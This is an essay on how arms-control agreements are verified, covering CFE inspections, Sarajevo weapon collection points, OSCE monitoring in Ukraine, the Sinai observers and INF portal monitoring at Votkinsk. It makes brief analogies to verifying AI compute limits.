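There is good evidence that observers can check an announced exercise against its announcement. Cases in which they were the first to reveal a planned attack or a large undeclared force are much harder to find. In 2021–22, satellites and intelligence services detected Russia's build-up near Ukraine months before the risk-reduction procedure began.

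Inspections may well have deterred a government from a secret build-up without leaving any record, especially in the late 1980s, when inspections were new and relations were improving. Without a record, it is hard to tell how often this happened, but the small inspection quota makes it unlikely that fear of inspectors alone restrained anyone.

Intent is harder still to observe. An exercise can match its notice in every detail and still end with an order to cross the border, and the soldiers the observers meet may not know it is coming. Even the satellite pictures of 2021–22 did not settle whether Russia intended to invade. French intelligence accepted that the forces were there but doubted that Russia would use them to invade, because it thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm.

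Defenders of the regime can reply that a refusal is itself a warning. ElBaradei made this argument about obstruction in general, and Schaller makes it about a proposed OSCE fact-finding mission. The more often states with nothing to hide also refuse, the weaker the warning is.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is preparing an attack, and that a state preparing one would refuse inspectors 95% of the time. A refusal raises the 10% chance to about 68% if peaceful states refuse 5% of the time, but only to about 17% if they refuse half the time.

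By February 2022 Russia's behaviour was closer to the second case. It had also avoided Ukraine's questions in April 2021, when no invasion followed, and the pandemic had given governments an ordinary reason to turn inspectors away. Its silence supported the warnings American intelligence had already published, but would have been weak evidence without them. A refusal is a strong signal only if states routinely accept inspections in quiet years and the other parties treat every unexplained refusal as unusual.

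## Counting heavy weapons at declared sites

Inspectors under the CFE Treaty counted weapons, a simpler task than observing an exercise and judging what the army is doing. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, hoping to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe impossible. It capped five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

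The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) sets the same limits for both alliances. The table compares these limits with the weapons that the states declared in November 1990, as listed in *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's official history of the American inspections. The last column shows how many weapons all the parties together had given up by the November 1995 deadline (Wallner, 1997, in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*).

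| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | NATO, declared 1990 | Warsaw Pact, declared 1990 | Reductions by November 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 18,295 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 17,435 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 2,096 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 249 |

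The reductions came to 47,424 weapons, 95% of what the treaty required. They were expensive. Germany, which had inherited the East German army's stocks, spent more than 100 million marks, even though it met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Belarus stopped its reductions for eight months in 1995, saying it would rather sell its tanks than pay to destroy them, and resumed after Germany promised help.

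### From the data exchange to the count

Inspections started from a list that each state gave the others every year, showing its units, their locations and the number of weapons of each type they held. Each inspectable entry was an "object of verification" under the treaty. It was usually a brigade, regiment or independent battalion, but it could also be a depot, training school or airfield, and one large base might contain several.

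Inspecting one barracks cannot show whether a whole alliance is within its limit. With the lists, inspectors only had to test individual entries, because if every entry is true and none is missing, anyone can add them up and compare the total with the limit.

The *Protocol on Inspection* required each state to accept inspections of 20% of its objects of verification in the first 120 days, called the baseline period. The figure was 10% a year during the three years of reductions, 20% in the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that. No country could use more than half of another's inspection quota in a year.

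Suppose a British team wanted to count the tanks of a Russian regiment. Britain had to give at least 36 hours' notice that the team would arrive at a particular airport, but didn't have to say which base it would visit. The team could have up to nine inspectors, who named a declared site between one and 16 hours after landing. Russia normally had nine hours to get them there. At the base they received a diagram of the site and had half an hour to choose the object of verification. The host then briefed them for up to an hour on how many weapons were present and where. They could spend up to 48 hours at the site and split into up to three groups.

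The host therefore learned the name of the base up to ten and a half hours before the count began. Unlike the INF treaty, the protocol does not freeze movements, so it did not stop the regiment from driving some of its tanks off the base before the count.

The drafters relied on explanations instead. If the base had fewer weapons than the latest list showed, the host had to say in the briefing where the others were. If it had more, the host had to say where the extra ones had come from, when they had arrived and how long they would stay. When the difference was more than 15%, the inspectors could go straight on to the place the host had named. A host that sent tanks away to avoid a count therefore had to give an explanation that the same team could check soon afterwards, although smaller differences were easier to explain away.

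The treaty's definitions suited inspection by eye and tape measure. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. Artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. For vehicles that look like armoured personnel carriers but have no room for an infantry squad, inspectors could have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside. They could also look into a hardened aircraft shelter but needed permission to enter. If the host refused entry, it had to bring any weapons covered by the treaty outside on request.

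The counting rules left out some weapons, including those in museums, used only for research or awaiting export. Inspectors could count every tank at a base correctly and still disagree with the host about which ones belonged in the total. Wallner reports that several countries lowered the number they had to destroy by declaring weapons to be for export. Russia also listed several hundred as due to leave the treaty area, though the treaty doesn't exempt such weapons.

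### When the numbers did not match

Inspectors and escorts had to try to settle factual questions on the spot. The inspectors recorded any unresolved question as an "ambiguity" in their report, with the host's explanation and any photographs. Governments could then raise it in the Joint Consultative Group, a Vienna-based committee of all the treaty parties.

The most serious dispute of the baseline period was over where declared sites ended. The negotiators had agreed that a site extended to its outermost boundary, and that inspectors could go anywhere inside except areas belonging only to another unit. Harahan and Kuhn write that in August 1992, Russia and some other states began supplying diagrams that drew a tight line around each unit and left out the areas that units shared. On one base, the line between two declared sites ran through a dormitory.

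On 4 September an American team under Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz went to a regiment at Novyy, in Russia, to contest this. Karcz showed the escorts the real boundary of the base on a map made from overhead photography. The chief escort consulted Moscow and refused to change the diagram. Karcz inspected the area he was allowed to see and recorded an ambiguity, one of eight that American teams recorded over site boundaries during the baseline period.

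The new diagrams also made inspections much less of a surprise. Previously, inspectors at the airport named the base they would visit and chose a regiment after reaching it. Now that each regiment was a separate site, they had to name the regiment at the airport. The American ambassador in Vienna, Lynn Hansen, objected that the host could use the journey time to move equipment across a road into a neighbouring site. Russia corrected its diagrams that December, after several more inspections by American and allied teams and repeated discussions in Vienna. Belarus and Ukraine did not, and an American team at Stryy in Ukraine still recorded the same complaint in March 1995.

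In a later case the parties changed the limit instead. The treaty set extra limits for the northern and southern edges of the area, known as the flanks, and Russia wanted more weapons in the Caucasus, especially after war broke out in Chechnya. When the flank limits took effect in November 1995, Russia was over them. Its data understated the excess by leaving out the marines, the coast guard and a parachute regiment, but the other parties knew this. In May 1996 they agreed to shrink the flank zone and to set temporary ceilings close to Russia's existing holdings there. In return, Russia accepted ten more inspections a year and more frequent reporting. The data exchange had revealed the violation, but the other governments decided that keeping Russia in the treaty mattered more than the original limit.

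### The inspection record

States carried out 2,351 inspections between the summer of 1992 and November 1995, according to a German government report that Wallner cites. Apart from isolated cases, inspectors found no serious difficulties or signs of violation, and most of the declared information proved accurate. The Western countries carried out 1,557 of the inspections and pooled their data. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none, and fighting kept inspectors out of parts of the Caucasus.

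Nearly all the American inspections were at declared sites. The United States made 44 inspections in the baseline period and 51 during the three years of reductions, and only seven of these 95 were challenge inspections.

The Florence Agreement of June 1996, which followed from the Dayton peace agreement that had ended the war in Bosnia, copied much of this system. Its parties were the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Bosnia's two entities, the Bosniak-Croat Federation and the Serb republic. The agreement limited the same five kinds of weapon in a ratio of 5:2:2, so Yugoslavia could have 1,025 tanks, and Croatia and Bosnia 410 each. Bosnia's share was split two to one between the Federation and the Serb republic. The parties had been at war only months before signing, but by the end of the reduction period in October 1997 they had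 eliminated about 6,600 heavy weapons. They exchanged data and inspected each other, as under the CFE Treaty, and OSCE personnel assisted their inspection teams. The agreement's record suggests that counting can work between recent enemies, at least when outsiders have pressed for the agreement and help with inspections.

### What a sample of sites can show

Inspectors who visit only a fifth of the sites can still have a good chance of catching a violation, as long as it affects several sites on the list. Let *N* be the number of declared sites, *d* the number in violation and *n* the number that inspectors pick at random. The chance that they miss every violating site is

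C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top line counts the selections that contain only honest sites, and the bottom line counts all possible selections.

If 5 of 100 sites are in violation and inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance of missing all five is about 32%. If the violations continue and the inspectors draw a new sample of 20 in each of three years, the chance of missing them every time is 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32, or about 3%. Under the CFE quotas, inspecting 20% of sites in one round, 10% in each of the next three and 20% in the last would leave about a 2% chance of missing the same five sites throughout.

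These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit the site. If they recognised it only four times in five, the chance of missing every violation in a single round of 20 inspections would rise from 32% to 41%. Violations are also much easier to miss when they occur at fewer sites. If only one site in 100 is in violation, three rounds of 20 inspections will miss it about half the time.

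A government with good satellite pictures can improve on random selection by sending inspectors to sites where something looks odd. But if inspectors always follow their suspicions, the host may learn which sites they are likely to leave alone, so it seems sensible to choose some sites on suspicion and others at random.

While states were still negotiating the CFE Treaty, two American analysts, Strait and Sicherman, studied how many inspections it should allow. In *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* (2008), they weighed the chance of detecting a violation against the chance of a false accusation.

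These calculations cover only declared sites. Inspectors could visit all 100 every year and still have no chance of finding an undeclared 101st. The same is true of a hidden data centre under the 10^26 rule.

The CFE Treaty let inspectors look for weapons outside declared sites by requesting a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres. Russia west of the Urals could be divided into roughly 60,000 areas of that size, so inspectors needed to know roughly where to look before making a request. The host could still refuse.

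### The Soviet weapons that left the count

The largest discrepancy in the CFE count arose before the treaty took effect. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks west of the Urals. In its declaration of November 1990 it listed 20,694, and its figures for artillery and armoured vehicles had dropped similarly. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons seemed to be missing.

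In 1990, according to Harahan and Kuhn, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the CFE Treaty would not apply. This was legal because no country had signed the treaty yet. A congressional committee's report, in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, attributes the move partly to Soviet troop cuts and agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that only about half as many Warsaw Pact weapons would be destroyed as the 100,000 officials had once expected.

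Inspectors did not uncover the move, because inspections had not begun. Much of the information came from the Soviet government itself. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent detailed figures to the American secretary of state in October 1990, and a Soviet general had described the transfers at a Pentagon press conference. The United States could also check the Soviet account against its own intelligence. Harahan and Kuhn write that in January 1991 American intelligence estimated the real discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000 weapons, and the issue became less pressing.

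The Soviet Union had also reclassified weapons that stayed in Europe. It transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created a new coastal defence force. Together these units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, and Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. They made a similar claim for 1,791 armoured vehicles belonging to the nuclear missile forces. Western governments discovered this by comparing the Soviet declaration with what the two sides had negotiated.

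Removing units from the list also reduced the number of inspections, because the quota was a percentage of the list. The Soviet Union's objects of verification fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. The quota for the baseline period was 20%, so this reduced the number of inspections in that period from about 300 to fewer than 200.

Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the two sides settled the matter. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval and coastal weapons towards its limits and to eliminate an equal number elsewhere. The units remained closed to ordinary inspections but open to challenge inspections. In April 1994 an American team used a challenge inspection to visit coastal defence and naval aviation forces at Arkhangelsk.

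The Soviet Union promised that by the end of 1995 it would destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals. It accepted no inspections there, but said it would provide enough visible evidence for others to confirm the reductions, mainly by satellite. Russia had done only about a third of the work by the deadline. It blamed the cost, and the other parties gave it until 2000. They also agreed that Russia could in some cases leave vehicles outside with their hatches and engine covers open until the weather ruined them.

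### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the more serious case, because it hid a weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared nuclear material. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, which the routine inspections did not cover.

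The programme came to light after the Gulf War, when UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors much stronger powers. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about large magnets for separating uranium, and American intelligence tracked the equipment in satellite pictures. In June 1991 inspectors acting on this information photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military site, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. In September inspectors found documents in Baghdad that described work on the weapon itself.

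In 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel that was under safeguards. The plan depended on finishing before outsiders could react, so visiting the right site would have helped only if inspectors returned often enough.

In the Arms Control Association's *Iraq and the Value of On-Site Inspections*, Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, concludes from Iraq that inspections can prove that something exists but never that it does not. Each visit covers one place at one time, so inspectors can make a wider claim only by combining many visits with interviews, records and satellite pictures.

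Inspectors can still get fairly close to the truth. Before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its major weapons programmes, while American officials insisted that it had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion with more people, more time and better access, reached essentially the same conclusion as the inspectors. But the UN teams had powers that no state would grant in an ordinary treaty.

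The IAEA tried to get some of the benefit without those powers through the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and can ask for access to other places to resolve questions. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

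The protocol also allows inspectors to take environmental samples outside declared nuclear locations. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory tests it for tiny particles of uranium. Enriched particles can show that enrichment took place, even after the machines are gone.

If the protocol had been in force in Iraq in the 1980s, Iraq would have found it much harder to conceal the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but the IAEA would still have needed a reason to go to Tarmiya. The protocol makes it possible to find an undeclared site, but the odds depend largely on what the agency learns from satellites, trade records and the intelligence services of its member states. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to hide something can decline to join.

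### How the CFE regime ended

The treaty's limits assumed two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (OSCE, 1999) would have replaced the limits for each alliance with national ones and capped the weapons on each country's territory, including foreign ones. NATO countries withheld ratification (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet*, 2022) because they wanted Russia to first honour its promises to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. The agreement never took effect.

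Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007, complaining about the unratified agreement and NATO's expansion. It stopped supplying CFE data and accepting CFE inspections. Dunay considers the suspension hard to fault legally, since a state that has the right to leave a treaty arguably also has the right to suspend it. NATO members kept sending Russia their own data for several years, hoping it would return, and stopped in 2011. Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023. The NATO countries that belonged to the treaty responded by suspending their own participation.

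When Russia refused even the declared-site inspections it was obliged to accept, the inspectors could only ask again and report the refusal. Their governments could have retaliated sooner, but they would have lost what remained of the treaty among the other parties. They still had satellites and, until Russia stopped cooperating there too, the more limited exchanges under the Vienna Document. Satellite images can show how many tanks are parked in the open, but not how many are inside a shed, which an inspector with the right to enter could have counted in an afternoon.

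## Keeping watch over stored weapons and factory gates

A count of tanks starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. Some regimes have therefore kept monitors in one place for years, or sent them back every few weeks. Monitors have watched stored artillery in Bosnia and Ukraine, troops in the Sinai desert, and the gates of two missile factories. Some could request air strikes and others could only write reports, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a monitor's authority matters.

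### What "control" meant in Sarajevo

Bosnian Serb forces began shelling Sarajevo in April 1992, and by 1993 about 1,000 shells were landing there on an average day. On 5 February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in the Markale marketplace. Four days later NATO issued an ultimatum that gave Bosnian Serb forces ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the city centre, or to regroup them under the control of UNPROFOR, the UN peacekeeping force (NATO, 1994). The Bosnian government had to put its own heavy weapons within this 20-kilometre zone under UNPROFOR control. After the deadline, NATO aircraft could bomb any heavy weapon still in the zone and not under UNPROFOR control, whichever side owned it.

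The ultimatum did not define "control", and officials spent much of the ten days arguing about what it meant. UN officials said they did not plan to insist that the Serbs move every gun. Jeremy Boorda, the American admiral who would command any air strikes, said the weapons only had to be in a state where they "cannot be used", and that the UN was applying the same standard.

The two organisations also disagreed on how many guns there were. On 15 February UNPROFOR controlled 33 Serb artillery pieces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bosnian Serbs Balk Over Artillery for 4th Day* (1994). That was about 17% of the Serb guns in the area by the Pentagon's estimate of 200, and less than 7% by the UN's figure of 500. Officials then stopped announcing the tally, partly to help the Serbs comply without losing face.

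The standard for "control" of the guns kept getting looser. The Serbian Digest reported at the time that it first meant withdrawing them, then having UNPROFOR supervise them on the spot, and that in the end the guns could stay where they were.

The Los Angeles Times' *Above Sarajevo, Control of Arms Far From Clear* describes the result in the village of Osjek just after the deadline. Second Lieutenant Spike Martin and about twenty British soldiers were officially in control of 18 guns scattered along more than a mile of hillside, but they could see only one. Some of the others were at least half an hour's walk away, and several still pointed at Sarajevo. Nobody had asked the British to inspect, move or disable any of the guns. The Serb soldiers outnumbered them by at least three to one. Only one gun had left its position, and the Serb commander kept the keys to the truck towing it.

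An American liaison officer said the British would destroy the guns if anyone tried to take them, but Martin said his orders allowed him to fire only in self-defence. His platoon was therefore only observing the guns, regardless of what the UN called its role, and it did not observe them very well.

Osjek was one of eight official collection points. The UN commander in Bosnia, Michael Rose, said another 18 places with Serb guns were under UN control, and NATO reconnaissance flights found at least six more. Two days after the deadline, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the UN had found dozens more heavy weapons in Serb-held territory.

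Even so, the shelling almost stopped. A 1999 UN report on the fall of Srebrenica, another besieged Bosnian town, also covers Sarajevo and describes a substantial drop in firing and several months of fairly normal life there. In May 1994 the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that no one had attacked Sarajevo with heavy weapons since the agreement took effect. He credited "enforcement by a credible third party", meaning NATO's threat of air strikes. Martin's platoon could not have stopped the guns from firing, so NATO's threat is a more convincing explanation than the collection points themselves.

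### How the guns left the collection points

UNPROFOR sent several hundred soldiers, mainly French and Ukrainian, into Serb-held territory to watch the collection points. Some observers objected that the soldiers could become hostages. In April 1994 NATO aircraft bombed Serb forces attacking the town of Goražde, and the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel, most of them soldiers from the collection points. The Serbs released them after a few days, when NATO agreed to stop its combat patrols over the town.

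On 5 August 1994, Serb forces took five heavy weapons from a collection point. UNPROFOR asked NATO for a limited air attack on a Serb armoured vehicle in the zone, and the Secretary-General later reported that the Serbs had removed no more weapons.

The arrangement collapsed in May 1995. On 22 May the Serbs took two weapons. Government forces then took back some of their own, and the Serbs took three more. UNPROFOR ordered both sides to stop firing and return the weapons or remove them from the zone. The Serbs did not comply, and on 25 May NATO aircraft hit two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. Serb forces responded by shelling several towns, killing 71 people in Tuzla.

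NATO bombed again the next day, and the Serbs seized several hundred UN personnel, including soldiers from the collection points. By that afternoon more than 400 were hostages or unable to leave their posts. Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. Serb guns, including some inside the collection points, kept firing on Sarajevo.

The UN's most senior official in the region told the commander to put the safety of his personnel ahead of the mandate. The Serbs released the hostages in June, and the UN found no evidence that it had promised to end the air strikes in return. The shelling of Sarajevo continued until NATO began a much larger bombing campaign at the end of August.

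UNPROFOR had essentially the same mandate in May 1995 as in February 1994, but the Serbs had learned more about air strikes by then. NATO could bomb only if both a UN and a NATO commander agreed, and the UN's soldiers were sitting next to the guns, so the monitors meant to support the threat of force had become a reason not to use it. On 24 May, the day before the first strikes, the general commanding UN forces in the former Yugoslavia advised the Security Council to give up the collection points, because watching them was difficult, exposed his soldiers and might not be useful.

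### Storage after the Dayton agreement

The Dayton agreement of December 1995 created a much stronger force, the NATO-led IFOR, with about 60,000 troops. The agreement's military annex gave the parties 120 days to move their heavy weapons into barracks or other places designated by the IFOR commander. The commander could compel them to move weapons and could use force without first asking the UN. These powers gave IFOR control over the weapons, and its soldiers served in large, well-armed units that would have been hard to take hostage.

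The parties put most of their heavy weapons into storage during 1996. IFOR arrived after they had agreed on a map and stopped fighting, so they had less use for the guns, whereas UNPROFOR had tried to keep artillery away from an army in the middle of a siege. The parties also accepted inspections under the Florence Agreement six months after IFOR arrived, which suggests that by then they were willing to limit their weapons. IFOR's greater authority and larger number of troops therefore may not fully explain why it succeeded where UNPROFOR failed.

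### Ukraine, 2015–22

In the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, Ukraine and the Russian-backed forces in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions agreed to pull their heavy weapons back behind lines that varied by weapon type. The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, made up of unarmed civilians, had to check whether they had done so.

The OSCE mission's mandate promised it "safe and secure access throughout Ukraine" and required it to report any restrictions on its movement (OSCE, 2021). But the mission had no authority over the weapons. According to an OSCE leaflet (2021), it is up to the sides to stop the fighting, and monitors report facts and don't investigate.

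The monitors visited storage sites, looked for the weapons that each side had declared or that they had seen there before, and reported what was missing. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission confirms all weaponry stated for pullback kept at storage sites* (2015) reports that in October 2015 they found all the declared mortars at one Ukrainian site and one site in Luhansk. The Kyiv Post's *Seven Grad rocket launchers missing from storage areas for withdrawn weaponry* describes a tour of seven Ukrainian army storage areas, where they found two rocket launchers missing from one area and five from another. The news agency UNIAN reported that eight tanks were "again missing" from a permanent storage site in Donetsk, and quoted an OSCE spokesman as saying that some storage areas were completely empty.

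A weapon missing from storage might not have returned to the front, so the mission reported separately on weapons it found on the wrong side of the withdrawal lines and on weapons that were far enough back but outside the designated storage sites. Ukrinform's *OSCE spots 119 weapons of invaders located outside designated storage sites* describes one set of aerial images in which four weapons violated the lines and 119 were in the second group, all in training areas held by the Russian-backed forces. Monitors could not easily keep track of weapons moving around a training area.

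The number of weapons the mission saw over the lines hardly changed, from more than 1,800 in 2020 to 1,892 in 2021. Its monitors faced almost 850 restrictions on their movement in 2020 and 851 in 2021. The 2020 figures come from Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) and the 2021 figures from UATV (2022). In 2021 the mission also recorded 2,386 cases of signal interference and almost 94,000 ceasefire violations, including 1,133 explosions that it attributed to heavy weapons.

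These totals are hard to compare with a CFE count. Monitors who pass the same parked howitzer twice may record it twice, and they will miss one they cannot reach. In 2020, areas outside government control accounted for 87% of the weapons monitors recorded over the lines and about 96% of the restrictions on their movement. Since monitors were blocked most often in those areas, the true share of weapons there was probably higher than 87%.

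Patrols that were denied entry could still gather some information. UNIAN's *OSCE spots six Gvozdika howitzers in DPR-controlled areas* (2017) reports that in July 2017 monitors could not enter two holding areas in Donetsk but saw six howitzers from a distance. The monitors said they could not verify the guns as withdrawn because the guns' storage did not meet the agreed criteria. The obstruction was worse by 2021, when TASS carried a statement in which the OSCE's leaders complained that restrictions were "effectively preventing" the mission's operations.

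The mission gave governments a detailed public record of which side was breaking the agreement and where. That is much of what observers can be expected to do, but the record did not make either side pull back all its weapons. After invading in February 2022, Russia refused to extend the mission's mandate, which expired at the end of March.

### Sinai since 1982

The Sinai Peninsula is the most encouraging case. Egypt and Israel fought over it repeatedly before their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel returned it to Egypt and both countries limited their forces near the border. The Soviet Union would not agree to a UN force, so in 1981 the two countries and the United States set up their own, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). It deployed in March 1982, and the three governments shared the cost, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Multinational Force and Observers (MFO)*.

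INSS's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* describes the treaty's four zones. Egypt may keep up to a mechanised division in Zone A, in the west, but only border guard battalions in Zone B. In Zone C, next to the border, it may have only civilian police. In Zone D, a strip inside Israel, Israel may have up to four infantry battalions. Military aircraft may not operate over Zones B and C.

Civilian observers do most of the checking. They drive through all four zones in all-terrain vehicles or fly over them in helicopters, accompanied by liaison officers from the host country. According to the MFO's *News & Media* page, they completed their 1,000th verification mission in February 2024, an average of about 24 missions a year. The limits suit this kind of inspection because a patrol can notice that an armoured brigade has arrived in Zone C without finding every rifle there, and a desert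 has few places to hide a brigade.

The MFO also has soldiers, mostly stationed in Zone C. The Washington Institute counted 1,656, from twelve countries. Their mandate includes preventing violations, but they would have little chance of stopping a mechanised division. The Middle East Institute's *Multinational Force Observers and Sinai Storm* calls the MFO an "all-but-unarmed peace-observing force". If the MFO finds too many troops in a zone, it tells the two governments, which have to resolve the problem.

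Egypt and Israel have not fought each other since signing the treaty, and their force limits have mostly held. The MFO does not publish a tally of violations, so outsiders cannot say how often either side has exceeded the limits. The biggest strain came from an Islamist insurgency in northern Sinai, which in the Middle East Institute's view ruined the monitoring mandate. Egypt needed more troops there than the treaty allowed, and Israel, which also wanted the insurgents defeated, agreed to the extra troops. An agreed exception is not a violation, but it makes monitoring harder because the monitors have to track what each side has permitted as well as what the treaty says. In 2025, Israeli officials complained that Egypt was building up more forces in Sinai than it had permission for.

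The limits have probably held because both governments have wanted peace more than they wanted troops in the desert. Monitoring still helps, because each side can pull back without trusting the other's word, and monitors can check a rumour about tanks in Zone C within days. Both countries also had reason to believe monitoring could work, because American-run sensors had covered the approaches to the Sinai passes until January 1980.

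### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF treaty was especially hard to verify at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The clearest measurable difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

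The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside the factory day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate, but they could not go inside, according to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. In return, the Soviet Union got the same right at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Both teams started work on 2 July 1988, with 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna.

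At Magna, inspectors watched the traffic and checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or cargo declared to be longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. At Votkinsk, they weighed and measured every wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look through its open end at the missile inside.

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, took much longer to install than planned. A year after the treaty took effect, Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings for it, and officials still had to approve the equipment and procedures. Opponents of the treaty in Washington, including Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify the peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

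Helms had a point about the gate, at least until the X-ray machine was running. Suppose 80 canisters left the factory in a year and four held banned missiles. Opening eight at random would find at least one of the four only about 35% of the time. A working X-ray machine could check all 80. But a government that smuggled out four missiles would also have had to hide them, with their launchers and crews, from satellites and from inspectors at its missile bases.

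**Measuring radiation.** The treaty also let inspectors measure the radiation from a missile's warheads. *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that this was the only part of the treaty's verification system that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through the missile's canister, so a detector held at agreed points outside it can show whether the pattern fits one warhead or three. In the late 1980s, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the first equipment to tell the banned missiles from the permitted ones, according to Sandia Lab News. This method was more useful at missile bases than at the factory gate, because missiles usually leave a factory without their warheads.

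Inspectors could use the X-ray machine and the neutron detector to answer a narrow question without learning much else. The factory had to do almost nothing except hold each wagon for inspection. The Soviet Union is not known to have sent a banned missile through the gate in the 13 years the Americans were there. Their right to inspect expired in 2001.

Votkinsk is probably the closest of these cases to an AI data centre, since the same facility could make both a permitted product and a forbidden one. But a missile can only leave through a gate wide enough for a railway wagon, whereas a finished AI model can be sent over a data cable.

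### The 9M729

Russia broke the INF treaty after the inspections ended. The fullest public account is a 2018 US statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, started test flights in the late 2000s and had finished them by 2015.

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but the violation was hard to see because a country could test a missile of that range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched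 missile with a banned range.

To prove a violation, the United States therefore had to show that both series of tests used the same missile. It did this with national technical means. The Insider lists the evidence as tracked launches, satellite images and telemetry (the flight data a missile transmits to its engineers). The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) also suggests that matching the missiles would have required intercepted telemetry. There was less doubt about where the tests took place. An independent analysis, *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), concludes that they were at Kapustin Yar, a test range Russia had already declared under the treaty.

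The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014). The public accusation came about six years after the first flight tests, which CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* dates to 2008. Russia denied breaking the treaty and asked how the Americans had reached their conclusion. It did not admit that the missile existed until Washington had published its name, and then said that the missile's range was within the limit. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of 9M729s. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

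Intelligence detected the violation before Russia deployed the missile in large numbers, but it was hard to use to convince anyone else. Washington could not publish the details without showing Russia what it could intercept, and The Insider notes that nobody can confirm the American claims from unclassified data alone. An inspection report signed by inspectors and escorts would have been easier to show to other governments. The war in Ukraine may now be providing more evidence. The Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times* points out that the attacks, if confirmed, would contradict what Russia said about the missile's range.

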